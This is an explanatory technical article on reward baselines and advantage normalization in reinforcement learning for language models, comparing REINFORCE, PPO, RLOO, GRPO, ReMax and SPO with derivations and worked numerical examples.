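# Baselines and advantage normalization in language model reinforcement learning: separating the credit due to a response from the difficulty of its prompt

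## Why a raw reward mixes the prompt's difficulty with the response's quality

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, mostly in two settings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of responses, and then use it to score each response. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This method suits mathematics and programming.

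In both settings the score depends on the prompt as well as the response. A model that solves one problem nine times in ten and another one time in ten will collect most of its rewards on the first, whatever the merits of each attempt. A reward model may give around 10 points to any sensible reply to one prompt and around 2 points to any sensible reply to another. Training requires identifying which responses were better than the model's usual ones for the same prompt, but the raw score mixes this with the prompt's effect. A baseline is a number that the training code subtracts from the reward to remove that effect. Advantage normalization rescales what remains, for instance by dividing it by a standard deviation.

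### One training step and the policy gradient

Each training step draws a batch of prompts from a dataset. For each prompt x, the language model writes a response y, and often several. The literature calls the model the policy, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses given a prompt. A reward model or checker assigns each response a reward R(x, y), and the optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters θ. The next step uses the updated model. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used batches of 64 mathematics problems with 4 responses per problem, and notes that even industrial-scale training often uses 16 or fewer responses per prompt.

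The aim is to raise J(θ), the average reward over prompts from the dataset and responses from the policy. (In RLHF the reward usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model; here it counts as part of R.) For a single prompt, the average reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of probability times reward. The score of a given text does not change when the parameters change, so the derivative falls on the probability alone:

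∇ Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)

The last step uses the rule that the derivative of a logarithm, ∇log π, equals ∇π / π. This turns the sum over all possible texts, which is too large to compute, into an average over responses that the policy itself would write. We can estimate that average by sampling a few responses, multiplying each one's ∇log π(y | x) by its reward and taking the mean. The mean is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J, which is called the policy gradient.

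The factor ∇log π(y | x) is the gradient of the response's log-probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely, and the score multiplying it as a measure of how good the action was. A positive score raises the response's probability, a negative score lowers it, and a score of zero leaves it unchanged. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so an implementation adds these up and multiplies the sum by the score, and software computes the derivative.

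Older applications of reinforcement learning treat each step as an action with its own consequences. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating the whole response as one action is more natural for language models, since the reward arrives only when the text is complete. The algebra below also treats the response as one action.

### Why a baseline adds no bias

Suppose the training code subtracts a number b from the reward before the update. The expected gradient changes by the average of b · ∇log π(y | x). If b does not depend on the response y, it can move outside the sum:

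Σ π(y | x) · b · ∇log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The expected update is therefore the same for any b, whether b is zero, a million, or a careful estimate of the prompt's difficulty.

The proof requires the baseline b to be independent, given the prompt, of the response that receives the credit (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*). The baseline may therefore use anything about the prompt, as well as the rewards of other responses that the policy sampled independently. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) gives the proof token by token, and there the baseline for a token may also depend on the tokens before it. This allows a value model, a network that predicts the reward from a partial response, to serve as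 a baseline. If b were the response's own reward, which violates the condition, R − b would always be zero and the model would learn nothing.

The same proof shows that any part of the reward shared by every response to a prompt contributes zero to the expected gradient, whether or not anyone subtracts it. So even without a baseline, training does not, on average, favour responses merely because their prompts were easy. If a prompt is scored generously, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, but the probabilities must sum to one, so on average the better responses gain. However, a training step uses only 4 or 16 responses per prompt, so the shared part of the reward does not cancel exactly and adds noise to the gradient.

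In a small example of how bad this can be, a prompt has only two possible responses, one right and one wrong, and the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of the right one. The success rate p, the probability of the right response, is 0.5. The log-probability gradient is 1 − p = +0.5 for the right response and −p = −0.5 for the wrong one. A reward model gives the right response a reward of 11 and the wrong one a reward of 10.

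- A right response contributes 11 × 0.5 = +5.5 to the gradient.
- A wrong response contributes 10 × (−0.5) = −5.0.

The mean is 0.25, which correctly favours the right response, but the standard deviation is 5.25, or 21 times the mean. With eight samples, the update points towards the wrong answer whenever three or fewer are right, which happens 36 per cent of the time. The standard error doesn't fall to the size of the mean until there are 441 samples. If we subtract 10.5 from each reward, the right response contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the wrong one contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every sample gives the exact gradient.

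Most of that noise came from the 10 points that both responses shared. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean gradient is still 0.25, but the standard deviation falls from 5.25 to 0.25. Such offsets are expected in RLHF because the usual training loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between its scores for two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the loss.

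### The advantage, and how much of the reward belongs to the prompt

The natural candidate for b is the reward that the current policy can expect on the prompt, V(x), the mean of R(x, y) over its own responses. The difference is the advantage:

A(x, y) = R(x, y) − V(x)

A positive advantage means that the response scored higher than the policy's average on this prompt. The advantages average to zero over all the policy's responses to a prompt. The exact value of V(x) is unknown, so training uses an estimate, and practitioners also use the word "advantage" for what they compute from it.

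With verifiable rewards, V(x) is the success rate. If an easy prompt has a success rate of 0.9, a hard one has 0.1, and the two are equally frequent, the mean reward over both is 0.5.

| Prompt | Response | Share of all samples | Raw reward | Reward minus 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (0.9) | right | 45% | 1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Easy (0.9) | wrong | 5% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Hard (0.1) | right | 5% | 1 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
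| Hard (0.1) | wrong | 45% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The raw reward's variance of 0.25 is the sum of a between-prompt variance and a within-prompt variance. The prompts' mean rewards lie 0.4 above and 0.4 below the overall mean, so the between-prompt variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within each prompt is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Therefore, 64 per cent of the variance in reward comes from which prompt the training code drew, and the other 36 per cent comes from differences between responses to the same prompt.

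Subtracting the overall mean of 0.5 leaves the variance at 0.25, because shifting all samples by the same amount doesn't change their spread. Subtracting each prompt's own mean reduces the variance to 0.09. Zeng and colleagues use an identity that explains both results. For any baseline b, the mean of (R − b)² on a prompt equals the variance of the reward on that prompt plus (b − V(x))². A baseline of 0.5 differs from each prompt's true value by 0.4, which adds 0.16, exactly the between-prompt part of the variance.

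The share of reward variance that lies between prompts depends on the training set. If every prompt had a success rate of 0.5, none of the variance would lie between prompts, and a single overall mean would be a perfect baseline. If half the prompts had a success rate of 0.99 and half had 0.01, 96 per cent of the variance would lie between prompts.

These figures describe the spread of rewards, but the spread of gradients is what disturbs training, and a smaller spread of rewards does not guarantee a smaller spread of gradients. In the one-parameter policy, the log-probability gradient is 0.1 for a right response to the easy prompt and −0.9 for a wrong one. With raw rewards, right responses contribute 0.1 to the gradient and wrong ones contribute nothing, so the mean is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.03. Subtracting the textbook baseline, the success rate of 0.9, changes the contributions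 to 0.01 and 0.81. The mean stays the same, but the standard deviation rises to 0.24, eight times what it was. The baseline that minimizes this noise is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared length of its log-probability gradient. For this prompt it is 0.1, far from the success rate.

The advantage is still a reasonable choice. Zeng and colleagues call the expected reward a heuristic that has become standard because the exact optimum requires squared gradient lengths, which take a lot of compute. The two baselines are equal when those lengths are unrelated to the reward. They are also equal in the example with rewards of 10 and 11, where both gradients have length 0.5, which is why the noise there vanished completely. A policy with a single parameter ties gradient length to correctness as tightly as possible, but there is no reason to expect so tight a link in a real response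 with hundreds or thousands of tokens. Still, a fall in reward variance suggests that the gradient is less noisy but does not prove it.

A further part of the gradient noise lies beyond the reach of any baseline. Different prompts call for different changes to the parameters, so the gradient varies with the draw of prompts even if the estimate for each prompt is perfect. Choi and colleagues separate this part out. With B responses in a batch and m responses to each prompt, the covariance of the gradient estimate is

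(1/B) × within-prompt covariance + (m/B) × between-prompt covariance

Here "between-prompt" refers to differences in the prompts' true gradients, not in their mean rewards. A baseline changes only the first term. The second term shrinks when the batch contains more distinct prompts.

Ahmadian and colleagues doubt that the noise is as serious for language models as for the systems on which reinforcement learning was developed. They argue that pretraining has already concentrated the probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so destructively large updates are less likely. In RLHF runs on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, they varied a setting that lowers the variance of the advantage estimate but adds bias, and the reward fell steadily as they moved towards lower variance. This is a good argument against accepting bias to reduce variance, but it does not apply to baselines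 that meet the independence condition, because those add no bias. Ahmadian and colleagues also report that a baseline from other responses to the same prompt is much more effective than a running average of all rewards.

### Subtracting and dividing are different operations

Before the update, training code commonly subtracts one quantity from the reward and divides by another, often in a single line. These two operations have largely different effects.

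Subtracting a baseline from the reward moves the zero point, which determines which responses in a sample count as better than expected. It does not change the expected gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. A poor baseline makes the gradient estimate noisier, but more samples reduce that noise.

Dividing all of a prompt's centred rewards by a fixed number c multiplies the prompt's expected gradient by 1/c. If c is the same for the whole batch, this only changes the learning rate. If c varies from prompt to prompt, training optimizes a different objective, in which some prompts count for more than others. For example, suppose c is the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, which is 0.5 at a success rate of 0.5 and 0.3 at success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by it multiplies the weight of the easy and hard prompts by 1.67 relative to the prompt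 with a success rate of 0.5. More samples will not remove this effect, because it comes from the changed objective rather than from noise.

The divisor can also differ between responses to the same prompt, for example when the code divides each response's summed token loss by its number of tokens. A wrong response of 1,000 tokens then receives a tenth of the penalty per token that an equally wrong response of 100 tokens receives. Liu and colleagues derive the policy gradient and conclude that neither the standard deviation nor the response length belongs in the objective.

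The derivation cannot show whether a changed objective is worse. Lambert points out that removing the division by the standard deviation reduces the weight on problems the model almost always fails, where a rare success may be the most useful signal in the batch.

### REINFORCE, PPO, RLOO and GRPO

The update with a baseline is older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a class of simple update rules, which he named REINFORCE, follows the gradient of expected reward. The name is an acronym, which Lambert explains as a reward increment equal to the product of a nonnegative factor (the learning rate), an offset reinforcement (the reward minus a baseline) and a characteristic eligibility (the log-probability gradient). *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function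 Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) generalized the approach, using a policy that has its own parameters and learns by the gradient of expected reward.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, became the standard method of RLHF. It takes its baseline from a learned value model and limits how far one batch can move the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once when PPO is used. They found that plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 per cent in win rate, depending on the model and the dataset. They also used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a 2019 method whose baseline is the mean reward of the other responses to the prompt. DeepSeekMath introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024, and DeepSeek later used it for its reasoning model R1. Like RLOO, GRPO has no value model. It subtracts the mean reward of the group of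 responses to a prompt, divides by the group's standard deviation and, in its original form, averages the loss over each response's length.

Each of these methods combines several design choices, so a comparison between two of them tests all those choices together. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, found that RLOO outperformed GRPO when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web. They saw no clear gain when they removed GRPO's two divisions, which RLOO lacks, and changed nothing else. They attribute RLOO's lead to always updating on responses from the current policy, whereas GRPO reuses responses from a slightly older one.

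## Subtracting a predicted reward: running averages, value models and a greedy reference response

RLOO and GRPO estimate V(x), the expected reward on a prompt, by sampling several responses to it. A training run can instead sample one training response per prompt and estimate V(x) from past rewards, one extra reference response, or a second network that predicts rewards. The baselines below are ordered by how much information about the prompt they use, starting with one that uses none.

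### A running average over all prompts

The cheapest baseline is the mean of all rewards so far:

b = (1/S) Σ R(x_s, y_s)

Here S is the number of training steps, and x_s and y_s are the prompt and response at step s. The training code stores one number and does almost no extra work. Ahmadian and colleagues used this baseline in their REINFORCE runs.

A running average removes an offset that all prompts share, but not the differences between prompts. If sensible replies score around 10 on one prompt and around 2 on another, equally frequent one, the average is 6, so nearly every response to the first prompt gets about +4 and nearly every response to the second about −4. In the earlier example with rewards of 11 and 10 and a success rate of 0.5, subtracting 6 lowers the standard deviation of the gradient from 5.25 to 2.25, which is still nine times the mean gradient.

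The average also lags behind the policy's current mean reward. If the mean reward rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 during training, the average of all past rewards is only 0.4 at the end. Giving recent rewards more weight shortens the lag but adds no information about the prompt.

### A stored estimate for each prompt

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep a separate running estimate for every prompt in the dataset. With rewards of 1 and 0, their method (SPO) stores two discounted counts per prompt, α for successes and β for failures. The baseline is the share of successes:

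v = α / (α + β), and A = R − v

After computing the advantage, the code adds the new result to the counts:

α ← ρα + R, and β ← ρβ + (1 − R)

The factor ρ is below 1, so old results gradually lose weight. Its value is ρ = 2^(−D/D_half), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's output distribution has changed since it last answered this prompt, and D_half is a constant that controls the rate of forgetting. Xu and Ding keep ρ between 0.875 and 0.96, which gives a memory of about 8 to 25 responses. For rewards other than 1 and 0, an ordinary exponential average of the prompt's rewards can replace the two counts.

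For example, a prompt with α = 2 and β = 6 has v = 0.25, so a correct response receives an advantage of 0.75. With ρ = 0.875, the counts then become 2.75 and 5.25, and the estimate rises to 0.34. The code has to compute the advantage before it updates the counts, because otherwise the baseline would include the reward of the response being credited and violate the independence condition.

The method stores only two numbers per prompt. Its main overhead comes before training, when Xu and Ding sample 8 responses to every prompt, though other runs with the same model and dataset can reuse the results. When they skipped this step, accuracy dipped early in training and never reached the level of the run that included it. The method also needs a fixed set of prompts that come up repeatedly, since a new prompt has no history.

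A stored estimate can be wrong because it is based on few responses or because it is out of date. A baseline that differs from V(x) adds the square of the difference to the variance of the advantage, by the identity given earlier.

- At a constant success rate, the estimate's own noise adds about 7 per cent to the within-prompt variance with ρ = 0.875 and about 2 per cent with ρ = 0.96.
- If the success rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 since the last visit and the estimate still stands at 0.2, the error adds 0.16 to a within-prompt variance of 0.24.

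Staleness therefore makes the gradient noisier, but it does not bias it, because the old results do not depend on the new response.

Baselines are harder to track in asynchronous training, where the policy changes while long responses are still being generated. Another response to the same prompt may finish in the meantime, and the code has to record which version of the policy produced each result. *SPO++* (2026) describes an asynchronous method that reads and freezes the baseline when it sends the request, and later attributes the result to the policy that generated it.

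Xu and Ding tested SPO by training Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with access to a Python interpreter. SPO used 2,048 prompts per batch with one response each, and GRPO used 256 prompts with 8 responses each, so each batch had 2,048 responses in both cases. On five competition benchmarks, the average accuracy of a single response was nearly the same, at 56.0 per cent for SPO and 55.7 for GRPO. The accuracy of the most common answer among 32 responses was 63.8 per cent for SPO and 60.4 for GRPO. SPO also normalizes advantages over the whole batch and samples prompts of medium difficulty more often, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

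An ablation with smaller batches comes closer to doing so. Xu and Ding removed the stored estimates but kept the normalization over the batch, and accuracy on the AIME 25 benchmark fell substantially. They label this run "w/o Baseline", but this normalization subtracts the batch's mean reward, so the run still had an overall average as its baseline. The result therefore shows how much accuracy can fall when differences in prompt difficulty remain in the signal. In the main experiment, the stored estimates cut the variance of the advantage by nearly half compared with raw rewards, which implies that roughly half of the variance in reward came from differences between prompts.

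The same work also compared SPO, whose baseline follows the policy as it changes, with A*-PO, which estimates the value of an optimal policy once, before training. SPO did better, but A*-PO also uses a different training loss, so its fixed baseline may explain only part of the gap.

### The reward of the greedy response

A policy usually writes by drawing each token at random from its predicted distribution. If it takes the most probable token at every step, it produces the greedy response ŷ, which is always the same for a given prompt and given parameters. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, use the reward of this response as the baseline:

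A(x, y) = R(x, y) − R(x, ŷ)

The greedy response does not depend on which response the policy sampled, so subtracting its reward keeps the gradient unbiased. The current policy generates it at every step, so it is never stale. Because the same reward model scores the sampled and greedy responses, any constant it adds to the score of every response to the prompt cancels exactly in the subtraction.

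The remaining error is the difference between the greedy response's reward and the policy's average reward, which can be large when rewards are either 0 or 1. If the policy's success rate is 0.9 and the greedy response is correct, the baseline is 1, which is off by 0.1 and raises the variance of the advantage only from 0.09 to 0.10. If the greedy response is wrong at the same success rate, the baseline is 0 and the error adds 0.81 to the variance. At a success rate of 0.5, the baseline is off by 0.5 whether or not the greedy response is correct, and the variance doubles from 0.25 to 0.50.

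Li and colleagues prove that the greedy baseline gives a less noisy gradient than no baseline for a task with two possible one-token responses, provided the better response has a probability of at most 0.5. They conjecture that the result holds in general. Even the two-response result requires positive rewards, because if the wrong response scores 0 and is also the greedy one, the baseline is 0 and has no effect.

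When Li and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model using REINFORCE without a baseline, the reward hardly improved, which they attribute to high gradient variance. ReMax, with its baseline, trained stably in the same setting. This is compatible with the view of Ahmadian and colleagues that variance is a lesser worry for language models, because their REINFORCE runs used at least a running average to remove the common offset.

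The cost is a second generation per prompt, which the training code scores but does not learn from. Li and colleagues compare the time per iteration with that of PPO, which has to train a value model:

- PPO: generation + 2 × backpropagation
- ReMax: 2 × generation + backpropagation

ReMax is therefore faster as long as generating a response takes less time than backpropagation through one model. In the ReMax paper's runs with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and sequences of up to 512 tokens, generation took 5.1 seconds per iteration for PPO and 10.6 for ReMax, while backpropagation took 52.9 seconds for PPO and 25.8 for ReMax. One pass over the data took 6.0 hours with PPO and 2.8 with ReMax. For reasoning models that write many thousands of tokens, one after another, generation may take longer than backpropagation, and PPO would then be faster.

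### A value model for prompts and partial responses

A value model, or critic, is trained to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the reward the response eventually receives. Unlike a stored estimate, a critic can make predictions for new prompts. It can also make a prediction at each token position t, written V(x, y_<t), from the prompt x and the preceding response tokens y_<t.

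PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the critic. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes the usual setup, in which the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. This gives the critic a useful start, but the reward model was trained on complete responses, while the critic has to score a response after its first few words.

The critic is usually about as large as the policy. Li and colleagues estimate that a model in training needs more than four times the memory of one that only makes predictions, because training also stores gradients, activations and the optimizer's data. The policy and critic are both trained, so together they take up most of the memory, and the critic accounts for roughly half. On four 80-gigabyte GPUs, PPO ran out of memory unless part of the data was moved to the computer's main memory, while ReMax fitted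 without doing so. In the conference version, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) put ReMax's memory saving at about 46 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The critic can also be wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training runs, points out that when the critic's predictions drift, the advantages drift with them. How much damage this does depends on how the training code uses the predictions.

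### Generalized advantage estimation

Without a critic, every token of a response receives the same advantage. If a model chooses the right approach and then makes an arithmetic slip, the update discourages the good choice as much as the slip. A critic can separate the two by predicting the reward as the response unfolds. If the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the model chooses its approach and then falls to 0.1 at the next step, it was apparently the choice that helped and the next step that hurt.

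Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, turned this idea into the formula that PPO uses. They developed it for simulated robots learning to walk. Let V_t be the critic's prediction before token t and r_t the reward that arrives with token t, which for language models is usually zero until the last token. (The per-token penalty for drifting from the starting model is left aside here.) The change in prediction is

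δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so V_{t+1} is zero there. The advantage of token t is a weighted sum of this change and all later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

The original formula also has a discount factor γ, which language model training usually sets to 1. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the formula keeps only the immediate change. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus the critic's prediction at token t.

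The following table applies the formula to the example, treating each step as one token. The critic predicts 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 before the three steps, and the reward is 0 because the final answer is wrong.

| Step | Change in prediction | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good approach | +0.3 | +0.30 | −0.08 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| Arithmetic slip | −0.7 | −0.70 | −0.75 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
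| Final answer | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

At λ = 1 the good approach gets −0.50 because of a later mistake. This penalty is noise that averages out over many samples, since other responses will follow the same approach without the mistake. At λ = 0 the good approach gets credit despite the later mistake, but that credit depends entirely on the critic's predictions. If the approach makes no difference and the critic wrongly raises its prediction to 0.8, the step gets +0.30 every time, and more samples don't correct the error.

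The prediction V_t meets the independence condition because it depends only on the prompt and on tokens before t, so it is a valid baseline for token t even if it is inaccurate. V_{t+1} also depends on token t. It cancels out of the sum at λ = 1, but part of it remains at any lower λ. Schulman and colleagues therefore find that λ = 1 adds no bias, however inaccurate the critic is, and that lower values add bias only if the critic is inaccurate. They consider bias a more serious problem than variance because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

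### What experiments show about critics

In the PPO runs mentioned earlier, Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ, trying 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The reward fell each time they lowered λ. The experiment covers one model, one dataset and critics from a standard setup, and a more accurate critic would introduce less bias at the same λ.

Their final win rates show no gain from using a critic, a network of billions of parameters, over a running average, which is a single stored number. As judged by GPT-4, REINFORCE with a running average won 70.7, 37.9 and 55.3 per cent of comparisons with reference responses in three combinations of model and dataset. A version with a critic and λ = 1, which credits each token separately, won 70.4, 36.4 and 52.3 per cent. Full PPO won 67.6, 29.2 and 32.0 per cent. These results fit poorly with Xu and Ding's, in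 which an overall average did much worse than per-prompt estimates. Perhaps the mathematics problems differed more in difficulty than the dialogues did in their typical reward, but neither work tests this.

The ReMax experiments suggest the same conclusion. ReMax and PPO both reached an average reward of 5.13 on the evaluation prompts. On a separate set of test questions, GPT-4 preferred ReMax's responses to PPO's 63.6 per cent of the time. ReMax's responses were also longer on the evaluation prompts, at 178 tokens against PPO's 132, so part of the preference could be due to GPT-4 favouring longer answers.

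All these runs used short responses. With long reasoning, a critic has more to offer, because it could show which of several thousand tokens mattered, but relying on it is also riskier. When λ < 1, the weight of the final reward is multiplied by λ for every token between it and the token being trained. At λ = 0.95, this weight is 0.6 per cent after 100 tokens and practically zero after 1,000. The training signal for the start of a long solution then comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions. If the critic predicts the same value throughout, the early tokens receive almost no signal. Setting λ to 1 restores the full reward to every token, but the critic then serves only as a baseline.

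There is little recent direct evidence on whether a critic helps. *What Broke & Why* argues that a critic requires too many resources where a program checks the answers and the run already samples many responses per prompt. Xu and Ding call critics unstable but did not train one for comparison. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) includes a small test of PPO against GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. After 250 steps with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 0.5665 and GRPO 0.5747 on a scale that combines accuracy and format. With one score for each method, a difference of 0.008 is too small to rank them. The result suggests at most that a critic does not hurt performance on short puzzles with a small model.

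### The baseline that minimizes gradient noise

All the methods so far aim at the expected reward V(x). Xu and Ding write that this is the baseline with the lowest variance. Schulman and colleagues are more careful and say that the advantage gives "almost the lowest possible variance". The exact optimum is the average mentioned earlier, which weights each reward by its squared gradient length. If s stands for the log-probability gradient ∇log π(y | x), the noise depends on the baseline through the mean of ‖s‖² (R − b)². Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

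b* = E[‖s‖² R] / E[‖s‖²]

Li and colleagues derive this formula in the spirit of Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) and cite Weaver and Tao (2001) for the general approach of subtracting a baseline in REINFORCE.

In the example with one right response, one wrong response and a single parameter, with a success rate of p and rewards of 1 and 0, the variance of the gradient from one sample is

p(1 − p) × (b − (1 − p))²

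The best baseline is therefore 1 − p. The table gives the variance for the easy and the hard prompt from the previous section.

| Baseline | Easy prompt (p = 0.9) | Hard prompt (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 0.0729 |
| Overall mean, 0.5 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Expected reward, p | 0.0576 | 0.0576 |
| Greedy response's reward | 0.0729 | 0.0729 |
| Optimum, 1 − p | 0 | 0 |

The expected reward does worse than no baseline not only on the easy prompt but also on average over both prompts.

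The toy policy has only one correct response. When it is right 90 per cent of the time, that response has a probability of 0.9, so there is little room to raise it and its gradient is small. A language model can usually write a correct solution in a vast number of ways, each with a tiny probability, so the toy result does not justify keeping difficulty in the reward.

Suppose instead that the policy chooses among 1,000 texts, each with its own parameter and a probability of 0.001, and that 900 of them are right. The success rate is still 0.9, but the squared gradient length is now 0.999 for every text, right or wrong. The weights in the formula are therefore equal, so the best baseline is exactly the expected reward of 0.9. Subtracting it cuts the gradient variance to a tenth of its value without a baseline.

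Real responses lie somewhere in between. A language model's parameters affect all its responses at once, and gradient lengths can differ systematically between right and wrong answers, for example because longer responses add up more token gradients. If the squared length of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and wrong answers have 3,000 tokens while right ones have 1,000, the best baseline at a success rate of 0.5 is 0.25. Hao and colleagues (2025) use a length-weighted average of this kind, which requires only token counts, not gradient lengths. Xu and Ding list it among the alternatives to GRPO's plain mean.

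## Subtracting the rewards of other responses to the same prompt

A training run that samples several responses to each prompt can estimate the prompt's difficulty from their rewards, without a critic, a stored history or an extra reference response. If three of four attempts at a problem fail, the problem is probably hard for the current policy. RLOO and GRPO build their baselines this way.

### The leave-one-out estimator

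Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, tested the idea on the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding a short round trip through a set of cities. Their network encodes a map once and can then sample many tours from it with little extra computation. On maps with 20 cities, they compared this approach with sampling a single tour and subtracting either a batch average or the result of a greedy tour. They concluded that sampling several tours per map achieves the same performance with less data. In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), the same three researchers credit the formula to Mnih and Rezende (2016).

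For one prompt x, the procedure is:

1. Sample G responses y_1, …, y_G independently from the current policy.
2. Obtain their rewards R_1, …, R_G.
3. For each response i, average the rewards of the other G − 1 responses: b_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j.
4. Compute the advantage A_i = R_i − b_i.
5. Average A_i ∇log π(y_i | x) over the group. The result is the prompt's contribution to the gradient.

Leaving out the response's own reward satisfies the independence condition. Given the prompt, b_i depends only on the other responses, and the policy drew those independently of y_i. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so

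E[b_i ∇log π(y_i | x)] = E[b_i] × E[∇log π(y_i | x)] = V(x) × 0 = 0

The baseline's mean is V(x) because each of the other rewards has that mean. On average, then, RLOO subtracts exactly the expected reward.

In the earlier example, with rewards of 11 and 10 and a success rate of 0.5, the gradient estimated from four responses without a baseline has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 2.6, and it points towards the wrong answer 31 per cent of the time. The leave-one-out baseline keeps the mean at 0.25 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.10. The estimate is then zero when all four responses are the same, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise points towards the correct answer.

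The proof fails if the reward of one response depends on the others. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), part of the reward compares each response with the rest of its group, so the other responses' rewards depend on the response being credited. The paper corrects this by recomputing the other rewards as if that response were absent. A bonus for variety within a group would cause the same problem. Kool and colleagues had a related problem when they sampled tours without replacement, so that no tour came up twice. Because such samples are not independent, they had to add weights to correct for the dependence.

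### The group mean gives the same advantages up to a constant

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the reward of the response being credited. This seems to violate the independence condition, but the effect is only a change of scale. The group mean M combines the response's own reward with the leave-one-out baseline:

M = (R_i + (G − 1) b_i) / G

Subtracting this from R_i gives

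R_i − M = ((G − 1)/G) × (R_i − b_i)

The factor (G − 1)/G is the same for every response in the group, so the group-mean version produces the RLOO update multiplied by a constant. For a group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the factor is 3/4:

| Reward | Mean of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −0.25 |
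| 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −0.25 |

Both columns of advantages would be the same if the rewards were 11, 10, 10, 10, because an offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels exactly. The advantages add up to zero in either version, so an update that raises the probability of some responses must lower that of others, even if all of them are good.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give the general formula for rewards of 1 and 0. If a share q of the group is correct, the leave-one-out advantage is G(1 − q)/(G − 1) for a correct response and −Gq/(G − 1) for a wrong one. The prompt's whole update is then

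(G/(G − 1)) × q(1 − q) × (mean gradient of correct responses − mean gradient of wrong responses)

The weight in front of the difference is 0.25 for the group above and 0.33 for a group with two correct responses out of four. Giving more weight to prompts of medium difficulty does not distort the gradient, because the exact gradient of the success rate p contains the factor p(1 − p), and the weight averages to that value.

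The effect of the factor (G − 1)/G depends on the rest of the training code. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) call the group-mean estimator technically biased but unproblematic, and Wan and colleagues note that a slightly higher learning rate compensates for the factor. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, which cancels most of the factor. If the code also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, the factor disappears. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardized RLOO advantages are exactly GRPO's.

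The constant does have an effect in two situations. The first is when an implementation adds the penalty for drifting from the starting model as a separate term in the loss. With groups of 8, the group-mean version multiplies the reward term by 0.875 but does not change the penalty, so the penalty counts for about 14 per cent more relative to the reward. The second is when groups differ in size, for instance because the code discards responses that timed out. The factor is then 0.5 for a prompt with 2 surviving responses and 0.875 for one with 8, so training gives less weight to prompts that lose many responses. The leave-one-out form avoids this distortion, though discarding responses can still introduce bias if the slow ones tend to be better or worse than the rest.

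### The noise of a small group

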